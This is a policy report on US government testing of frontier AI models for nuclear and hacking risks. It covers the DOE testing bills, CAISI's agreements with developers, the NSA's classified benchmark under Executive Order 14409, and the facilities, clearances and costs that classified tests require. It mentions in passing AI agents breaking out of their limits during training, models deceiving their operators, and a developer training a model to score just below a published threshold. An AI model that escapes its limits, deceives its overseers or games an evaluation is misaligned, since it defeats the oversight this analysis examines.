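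Deseret News asked Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, about small companies that the bill would miss. He cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that he said had built its model from the answers of American ones, and predicted that testing the large models would in effect test the smaller ones too. His argument is only partly convincing, because a model trained on another's answers may pick up its knowledge without its refusals, and not every small developer works this way. The better answer is that the NNSA needs no law to test DeepSeek's open-weight models, because it can download them.

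### Whether Congress should compel testing

Under a voluntary system, developers decide whether the government tests their models. A company that feared an embarrassing result could decline or send an old model without the public knowing. Anthropic, the only developer known to have put its models through classified nuclear tests at the NNSA, volunteered. At a hearing on September 30, 2026, Senator Blumenthal raised a similar objection to a White House safety pledge that Trump called "morally binding", saying companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

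A statute would bind the government as well as the companies, and the events of 2026 made this the stronger argument for one. Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, which arose from a dispute about military contracts, put the NNSA's tests of Claude in doubt. If Congress had required the tests, neither a presidential order nor the company's withdrawal could have ended them. The reports would also go to Congress, whereas Biden's yearly assessments went only to the president.

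Opponents of mandatory testing usually argue that it would slow American companies in a race with China. Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Supporters of testing have long claimed the opposite. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that assured safety would speed up adoption, as Liang (2024) reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The burden on developers depends mainly on whether they must wait for results. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not make them wait, so it would have little direct effect on the speed of releases.

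Critics have a stronger case about what the bill might lead to. The blog Chemical Facility Security News, in its *Review* (2025), noted that the bill gives the DOE no formal regulatory power, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is a regulatory scheme in practice and would certainly grow into an active one. The sponsors openly want the programme to produce recommendations on licensing. Supporters of the ATOMIC Act disagree about what they are proposing. Jacobs called its provisions "common-sense guardrails", while Caprio told Deseret News, "That's not putting guardrails on it."

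A programme holding the weights, code and training data of every leading American model would also be a very attractive target for foreign spies, and the government already struggles to protect its own secrets. The DOE could reduce the risk by destroying its copy of a model after testing, or by asking for weights only when it needs to fine-tune the model, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires neither.

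Compelling companies to submit their models may also get the government less than it expects. Testing a model well takes help from the people who built it, who know its weak points and how to get the best performance from it. A law cannot easily make those engineers volunteer what they suspect, even if it makes their company deliver files and attend meetings. Companies might still cooperate to protect their reputations or their government business, as they do now. A sensible law would therefore compel only access to the model and keep the exchange of expertise voluntary.

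Access to AI models is of little use to the department without people to test them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new money and allows 90 days, fewer than the 120 that Biden gave the NNSA to seek a much narrower capability. Fines would begin even if the department had no one ready to test the models. Hawley has since put more effort into liability, which makes companies pay for the damage their products do. At the September hearing he called for new legislation on harm by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Liability requires no testing staff, but it applies only after harm has occurred, so it is poorly suited to the risk of nuclear weapons.

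### Whether the DOE is the right home

No other agency rivals the DOE on nuclear risk, but its role in testing for other risks is disputed. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, welcomed Blackburn's plan to give CAISI a basis in law. But it found it "strange" that the same bill would create an entirely separate evaluation programme at the DOE within 90 days and with no additional appropriations. Developers could have to submit the same model to two agencies that ask overlapping questions.

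A supporter quoted in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a release from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, saw an "urgent need" for the DOE to test the most advanced systems for strategic risks. The department has closed computers, cleared scientists and long experience of keeping dangerous knowledge secret, all of which are useful for classified tests of any kind. They are much less useful for finding out whether a model deceives its operators, which researchers can study in the open, and no use for judging its effect on wages or competition.

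The DOE is also an enthusiastic customer for AI, so the conflict of interest at Los Alamos could arise across the department. The DOE's forerunner, the Atomic Energy Commission, had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought it too lenient. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body.

For these reasons, the DOE is suited to the job the ATOMIC Act gives it, but not to several of those in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. CAISI or a new agency could handle the broader risks and ask the laboratories to do any work that requires a security clearance. Biden's memorandum divided the work similarly.

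Other proposals would leave the DOE in a supporting role. The House draft described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI's work on voluntary standards and evaluations, and would have the DOE help run a shared testbed. The U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has the same two lead sponsors, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would have licensed assessors review how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk.

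The next Congress seems likely to follow these proposals rather than the DOE bills. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors of the DOE bills would have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is four short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs there, and Trump could still veto whatever passes. The main proposals on frontier model safety, surveyed in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would give new powers to the Commerce Department, its standards institute NIST, the Department of Homeland Security or a new agency. None would give new powers to the DOE.

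## Wider testing by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency

In 2026, two federal arrangements covered more developers than the NNSA's tests of Claude had. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, now has agreements with five American developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, gained the power to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need extra scrutiny. Both arrangements allow for classified tests, though neither is mainly about nuclear weapons, and both give the DOE a smaller role than Biden's 2024 memorandum did.

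### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The briefing also notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

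On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not explain which terms had changed. Lutnick had already made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

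NIST wrote that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. The NNSA is known to have tested two named models. But CAISI's total is little guide to the extent of its classified testing, because NIST did not say how many of the evaluations used classified information, or how many models and developers they covered. Some were clearly unclassified, since CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and again in May 2026.

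Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, though NIST did not name these developers. With these versions, evaluators can measure what a model knows and test the public version's refusals separately. Nobody has confirmed that the NNSA's tests of Claude used such a version.

### Classified tests and the TRAINS Taskforce

NIST says the agreements "support testing in classified environments", but it has not said whether CAISI has carried out a classified test under them or whose computers it would use for one.

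CAISI's staff would need help with such tests because other agencies hold the most sensitive knowledge about weapons. CAISI gets that help through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of government experts that it convenes. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The May announcement does not list the member agencies, but the DOE has been one since the taskforce began in November 2024.

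In principle, this gives a developer easier access to the weapons laboratories. Google DeepMind has no publicly known arrangement with the NNSA for nuclear testing, but under its CAISI agreement it could give a model to the Commerce Department, and a cleared DOE scientist could join the evaluation without the company having to negotiate a second contract. No public document shows that this has happened. NIST's description uses the word "may", so the DOE can decline to send anyone, and a scientist who attends still cannot tell the company which of its model's answers were right.

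It is also unclear who would lead a nuclear test under these agreements. Biden's memorandum had kept nuclear risk out of the Commerce Department's share of the work, but Trump rescinded it a month after the agreements came out, and nothing public has replaced that division. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, which include managing the voluntary agreements, testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risk. A later commerce secretary could therefore drop any of them.

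### The halt to CAISI's reports

Outsiders could examine CAISI's public reports more easily than any other part of the government's testing. On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause these reports while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the details. CAISI was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

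The Washington Post had already reported in May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). Nextgov/FCW saw the White House's plans as a sign that it preferred the intelligence agencies.

The White House did not confirm the pause. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". Members of Congress still took the report seriously. In a letter dated June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise. He argued for openness mostly on commercial grounds. He said CAISI's reports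 on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that open findings help other researchers build better tests.

By the autumn CAISI had still not resumed its regular safety assessments, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. This is an aggregator's rewrite of a news report, so it is weaker evidence than the original. One CAISI director lasted only days in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that officials there might soften or suppress findings that displeased the industry.

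CAISI still made some of its work public, issuing guidance on AI incidents in October with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance consists of ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing.

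Later that month the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop covered the release in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test has 600 questions whose answers could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous.

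The pause therefore seems to apply to CAISI's own reports on particular models, which customers, rival governments and sceptical researchers would most want to read. Tests that carry a private partner's name are still being published, as is general guidance.

### Executive Order 14409

The order behind the pause, Executive Order 14409, is about hacking. Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. An earlier draft would have let the government examine models for 90 days. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing in May, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

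The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) to develop a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests that measures how well a model can hack, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then decides whether a given model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

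The remaining steps are voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as banks or power grid operators, who get the model early so that they can repair their systems. Trump specified in the order that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence.

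The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which could come weeks before its public release, though news accounts often described them as a period before public release. Because the order says "up to" 30 days, a company that gave the NSA access for a single weekend would still be taking part. That may be too short to learn much. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noted in Rosen and O’Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* that outside evaluators who work with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they get.

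The DOE has no assigned role in this work. Trump did not name the department, the NNSA or the laboratories in the order, and they could be involved only through a general instruction to coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate". In a memorandum three days later, he told the Energy Secretary to help companies protect their technology, which supports the order's aims but does not involve the benchmark.

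The omission is reasonable on the order's terms, because the benchmark measures hacking and the NSA knows more about that than a weapons laboratory does. But a model with detailed knowledge of warhead design and no hacking ability would not be covered. In the institute's comments, Christopher Covino suggested a different role for the DOE's laboratories. They have test sites and long relationships with energy companies, so they could develop AI tools to defend industrial control systems and test them with the operators.

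### What the White House finished in August

The order gave the government 60 days, until August 1, to build the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been completed on time, but would not say what was in it or when companies would begin using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

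The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Only companies that take part will see the details, according to three people familiar with the discussions, cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covers or who may read it.

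Some of the secrecy comes from the order itself and some is a choice:

| Part of the scheme | Classified? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for hacking ability | Yes | The agencies, with assessments going to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Threshold for a covered model | Yes | The same |
| Voluntary framework | The order does not require it | Companies that take part |
| Names of covered models | Not stated | None published |
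| Criteria for trusted partners | Not stated | None published |

In August the White House told developers that the testing would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA can download and test these models once they are released, but the company cannot take the weights back after people have copied them, so a test before release is more valuable for these models than for any others. The administration also has a competing aim, since Cairncross wants the world to adopt American open-source AI, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that month.

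It is unclear whether the programme has tested anything. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on August 27 that his agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the frontier companies. He did not name any company or say whether one had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One added that "access" could mean using a model over a company's service, running a copy on the NSA's own machines, or receiving a model only for testing.

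### Whether developers can refuse

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued on the day of the signing that the scheme is less voluntary than it sounds. A developer can decline to take part and withhold its model, he wrote, but the NSA can still label the model as covered, using a benchmark the developer cannot see or contest.

Under the order's text, the label triggers no duty or penalty, and the company can release the model the same day. The worry is about what the government does outside the order, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes that case from the political left. The Commerce Department used export controls to force the June withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, ten days after the signing. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6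 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked for this. In early July the administration approved a general release. Adam Conner, who wrote the article and the October list of open questions, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

The events are well documented, but all took place before the framework existed. They show that the government can use its existing powers to hold back a model, and that OpenAI complied when asked. Just Security pointed out in June that the order cites no statute that would allow a permit scheme, and that courts would quickly block one. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* said the companies probably cooperated because they judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. If that is right, a developer could treat the NSA's label as a warning that export controls might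 follow, and publishing the framework would help show whether the developer has reason to do so.

### Secret standards and the problem of checking them

A classified benchmark can have the same flaws as a public one. Its questions may be too easy or test skills that matter little to real attackers, its graders may make mistakes, and its threshold may be set so that harmless models get the label or dangerous ones don't. Outsiders can run a public benchmark themselves and point out its flaws, but here only a few agencies can do so.

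Chance also affects the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the benchmark had 50 equally hard tasks and a model became covered if it solved 30 of them, or 60%. A model that solves 55% of such tasks in the long run should fall short, but it would have more than a one-in-four chance of reaching the threshold on a single run. One that solves 65% should qualify, but would miss the threshold nearly one time in five. An agency can reduce such errors by using more tasks and repeating runs. A developer told only whether its model was covered would not know whether the NSA had taken these steps.

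In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on October 9, 2026 by the research organisation Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. She argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch errors, and the scheme loses credibility. The order spreads the design of the benchmark over three departments, so the director does not set the standard alone. But he makes the final decision, and his agency probably knows more about offensive hacking than the other two.

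The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Defense One, the agency was already experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This conflict of interest might lead the agency to label a model as covered partly to get it early, or to hesitate to report a problem that would delay a tool its operators were waiting for. There is no evidence that either has happened. The DOE has a similar conflict at Los Alamos, where scientists rely on a model that the laboratory might one day have to assess.

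### Independent assessors

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are private or university-run organisations that work almost entirely for the government under long-term contracts. Her four candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have secure buildings and technical staff.

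The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. Federal officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu bases this arrangement on FedRAMP, the programme in which independent assessors check a cloud service before government agencies approve it. She accepts that an extra step takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already hold defence contracts.

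She would also have NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This half of the proposal is easier to adopt because the criteria reveal no secrets about hacking. Early access to the strongest models is also valuable, so firms left out will want to know why.

The assessors would be independent of the developers but much less so of the government. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, and these would speed up the work. But a centre that depends on renewing its defence contracts may find it hard to tell the Defense Department that one of its agencies has set a threshold badly. It would be better at finding technical mistakes, such as a broken task or a misread answer. Its reports would presumably be classified too, so the public would learn only that a second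 group of cleared experts had agreed with the first.

Even so, the DOE could supply a useful second opinion. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are also federally funded research and development centres, and they answer to a department with no stake in the NSA's benchmark. However, they know less about hacking than the NSA does, and Liu's proposal would let the Defense Department choose the assessors.

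Bearman, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubted that government evaluators alone could keep up with the number of new models, and suggested standards for giving qualified outside testers access. Outside testers would also add people able to notice a bad result, but those without clearances could not use the classified benchmark and would have to write their own.

### The reasons for secrecy

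Officials have offered little justification for withholding the framework. The White House official told Axios only that the government did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Forlini could not determine whether officials withheld it for national security reasons, to avoid comments from outside researchers, or for some other reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

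The case for a secret benchmark is much stronger. If test questions leak, they may enter a model's training data, and its score then reflects memory more than skill. Scale AI kept the DualChem questions private for this reason, although they are not classified. A realistic hacking test may also use unrepaired software flaws or techniques that the NSA itself relies on. If the threshold were published, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and foreign governments would learn how much hacking ability the United States considers dangerous.

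Companies that give the government access to unreleased models also want secrecy, so that rivals do not learn how capable the models are or when they will be released. The Congressional Research Service noted the risk that attackers would target model details held in federal systems.

These reasons justify keeping the questions, the threshold and the individual results secret, but not the rules of procedure. Publishing how a company applies, how long the NSA may keep a model, whether a company can appeal and what makes a partner trusted, for example, would not show anyone how to hack.

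The NSA could also be more open about old tests than the NNSA can. A fact about warhead design can stay dangerous for decades, but a software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once the software's owners fix it. The NSA could therefore retire some tasks each year, publish them after the flaws are fixed and let outsiders run older models on them. Researchers could then check whether the tasks were sensible and the scores reproducible, while the current test stayed secret. Nothing public suggests that the agency plans to do this.

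Foreign testers are another possible check, because Britain's AI Security Institute examines many of the same models before release. According to reports in September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them. The institute wrote that month that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. If American reviews come first and stay secret, the British results may be the earliest the public can read.

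### The September accord and after

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, did not change the order or the framework. Six companies signed the one-page accord, promising internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas the controls should cover, but does not mention nuclear threats. Liu's assessors would examine the government's own judgement, but the accord's auditors would examine the companies, and those without a clearance could not tell whether the NSA's benchmark was sound.

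Trump also ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order imposes no requirements on companies, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explained. On October 4 he announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, so coordination has moved further from the Commerce Department towards the intelligence agencies.

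In December the agencies behind the order published a conclusion about a threat to encryption without the evidence for it. AI companies had recently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects data and communications. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said that these advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They had assessed the matter with the companies concerned but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The same day the NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" in a release urging agencies to upgrade their encryption, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. Both descriptions can be true, since a threat may be serious without being immediate. Readers who wanted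 to judge the threat for themselves had to rely on what the companies and outside cryptographers had published.

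## What facilities, clearances and staff the work needs, and what they cost

Two years after its first classified tests of Claude, the NNSA was still acquiring the equipment it needed to test models quickly. The expansion of its testing capacity is the best public guide to the cost of this work, although the agency has published only a few of the prices.

### The cloud for Secret Restricted Data

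In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) opened its cloud for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services. Any government computer that handles secrets needs an authorization to operate, a formal decision that it may process information of a given classification. Officials usually grant one for a single system at a single site. The NNSA says the new cloud has an "enterprise" authorization, so the laboratories that design weapons and the plants that make them can share tools in one place.

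A shared cloud system could simplify AI testing by letting scientists at Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos use a single copy of a model. Without one, each laboratory would have to approve its own copy and run it on its own machine.

The authorization only covers information up to Secret, however. Some weapons information is Top Secret, as are many intelligence reports on what foreign governments and terrorists are attempting. The Top Secret cloud that held Claude may have excluded Restricted Data, so testers might not be able to use either system for a question that combined a secret design detail with a Top Secret intelligence report.

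The NNSA has not said it will test commercial models in the new cloud. It named the Genesis Mission as an early user and listed engineering, simulation and data analysis among the planned work. It gave no price and did not say whether the cloud has the chips a frontier model needs.

### The modernization award

The clearest public money for testing AI models against nuclear threats comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28,372,000 award to the NNSA that started in December 2025. By April 2026 the fund had transferred 37% of the money, about $10.5 million, and the NNSA had obligated (formally committed) $7.8 million.

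The award pays for three projects, only one of which concerns AI testing. That project would give the NNSA the means to "rapidly build, deploy, and rigorously test AI models for nuclear security". Another would let software draw the fire boundaries that analysts now draw by hand for FireGuard, which supplies wildfire alerts to the NNSA and other agencies. The third would move Turbo FRMAC, a desktop program for assessing radiological accidents, to the cloud.

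The fund does not publish how the money is divided. An equal split would give the AI project about $9.5 million, but there is no reason to expect one. Part of the AI money would also go to building the agency's own models rather than testing Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

The Technology Modernization Fund explained the award by saying that "limited AI development infrastructure prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". Biden's memorandum had told the DOE to seek a capability for rapid, systematic testing by February 2025. The NNSA evidently still lacked that capability ten months after the deadline and 20 months after it began red teaming Claude.

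### What a classified test needs

A classified test needs a secure room, an authorized computer with suitable chips, an agreement with the developer, a way to move the weights in and the results out, and people with the right clearances. Most published information on how long these take to arrange comes from defence contractors, who need similar rooms and computers. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) cover a public meeting in March 2026 at which contractors and officials discussed the delays. The DOE runs its own security system and publishes less, but ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, has reported its clearance times.

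| Need | Official rule | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room | The responsible agency must accredit it before use | 12 to 18 months, according to contractors |
| Authorized computer | An official must authorize it for the classification of the data | 64 days on average for defence contractors, against a limit of 90 |
| Suitable chips | They must be part of the authorized system | None |
| Agreement with the developer | Voluntary, so the two sides negotiate the terms | None; o3 reached Los Alamos more than three months after OpenAI announced the deal |
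| Moving weights in | The system's authorization must allow them | None |
| Moving results out | The DOE must review the report before release | Up to 90 days for a ruling on new information |
| Cleared testers | Q clearance and need-to-know for Secret Restricted Data | 144 to 174 days at the DOE in fiscal 2024 |
| Classification reviewers | Only trained derivative classifiers may compare replies with the guides | None |

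Some of these steps can overlap. For example, an agency can start clearing testers while builders finish the room, but it cannot authorize a computer before installing it.

### Rooms and computers

The best-known kind of secure room is a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, built to protect intelligence secrets. Guards and locks control who enters, staff leave their phones outside, and some rooms need shielding against eavesdroppers who pick up the faint signals electronic equipment gives off. At the March meeting, a contractors' representative complained that a new government tool for judging the risk from these signals was on course to rate every case "high risk", forcing companies to spend heavily on refitting rooms.

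A room that takes 12 to 18 months to build may not open until the model it was meant to test has been superseded. Anthropic, for example, went from Claude 3 to Claude 4 in 14 months. Anyone who wants to test models soon therefore has to use existing facilities, as the NNSA did with Amazon's Top Secret cloud.

The 64-day average for authorizing a computer looks much better, but it covers 548 contractor systems, many of them probably ordinary office machines or small networks. A cluster of AI chips running a company's unpublished software would be less familiar to the officials who check it. The average also excludes any approvals that special systems need before the authorizing office can begin.

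Renting cleared facilities is becoming an alternative to building them. Congress created a pilot programme that lets small defence contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's systems. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centres that already have SCIF accreditation. The plan addresses the intelligence agencies' shortage of new chips, which reportedly helped Anthropic win its exemption from Trump's order. But SCIF accreditation does not by itself permit Restricted Data, so nuclear testers would probably need separate approval from the DOE.

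The NNSA is also building its own secure rooms for counterterrorism work. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes a request for $26.5 million to complete renovations at a training and operations centre in Albuquerque for the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, whose members respond to lost, stolen or improvised nuclear devices. The renovations include a SCIF and a second type of secure facility for especially restricted programmes. The NNSA bought the building and expects to save 58% over its lifetime compared with ordinary federal construction. The department does not mention AI testing among the centre's uses.

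### Chips, weights and results

Moving a model's weights into a secure building is physically easy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model is harder, because the chips must hold all the weights in fast memory at once. If each chip has 100 gigabytes, the weights alone fill ten chips, and the model needs more memory to work in, so a tester might want 16. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, which could be several times larger or smaller than this example.

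A red team needs only a tiny part of a machine like Venado. Ten people typing questions leave even a small cluster mostly idle. Automated evaluations with thousands of questions use more computing power, but they can run overnight. The difficulty is getting a modest number of recent chips into a room approved for classified work and upgrading them as models grow.

The DOE has requested $25 million for Dirac, a dedicated classified computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that would model the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. This is a weak guide to the cost of a machine for AI testing, because Dirac is not meant for that work and may be much larger than a test would need. Still, the price suggests why a testing programme would prefer to share a computer.

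The agreement with the developer has to settle who supports the software when it fails, as well as how the weights are handled. A developer that wants to hold classified information itself must also declare its foreign ties on a government form and report significant changes within 30 days. At the March meeting, a contractors' representative said that one broad question on the form, about agreements with foreign persons, takes months of internal coordination to answer. An AI company with customers and investors in dozens of countries would have many ties to declare, so it has good reason to leave the classified information with the government or with a cloud supplier that already holds the approvals.

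Releasing results depends on classification reviewers, who also serve the laboratory's weapons work. They can quickly review a single reply that the classification guides cover, but a hundred long transcripts, each mixing textbook physics with possible secrets, could occupy a reviewer for weeks. Analysts on the NNSA's FireGuard project have a similar problem, doing intensive manual work across classification barriers even though their material is far less sensitive.

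Storage drives that may hold Restricted Data are a smaller expense. The DOE announced at the March meeting that it had finished its procedures for cleaning solid-state drives after several kinds of contamination. In the Defense Department's system, the agency that owns the data decides whether technicians may clean a contaminated drive or must destroy it.

Security failures can also lead to fines. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Santa Barbara Nuclear Lab Cited for Major Security Failure* (2026) reported that on October 16 the NNSA issued a preliminary notice of violation to the contractor that runs its Special Technologies Laboratory in California, proposing a $196,350 penalty for mishandling classified information. One of the four violations received the highest severity rating, which the government reserves for actual harm or a high potential for it. Officials have not said what the information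 was or whether anyone saw it without permission. The contractor could contest the findings. The fine would be small for a company that runs a nuclear laboratory, but a developer would have much more to lose if its model weights were mishandled.

### Clearance times

Applicants for a Q clearance first fill out a long questionnaire about their lives. According to NNSA's *Defense Nuclear Security*, they must pass a drug test within 60 days of signing it and submit fingerprints electronically before the application proceeds. Investigators then check the answers, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance (adjudication).

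The DOE's Q clearance is roughly equivalent to the Defense Department's Top Secret, and its L clearance to Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). The L clearance takes about half as long to process, but it does not permit access to Secret Restricted Data, so it is of little use for testing a model's knowledge of warheads.

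| Initial clearances | Period | Top Secret or Q | Secret or L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE, fastest 90% of cases | Fiscal 2024 | 144–174 days | 82–98 days |
| Whole government, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 205 days | 92 days |
| Defence contractors, all cases | Latest figures, fiscal 2026 | 243 days | 197 days |

The rows are not directly comparable. The first two leave out the slowest tenth of cases, and the government-wide figures, from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q2*, combine agencies with different procedures. The last row, from ClearanceJobs, uses a new counting method that includes every case. The DOE figures may also be too low. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that much of the clearance data agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 underestimated the time taken, because of an error that affected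 95% of the clearances completed across the government. A manager hiring an uncleared tester should probably plan for six to eight months.

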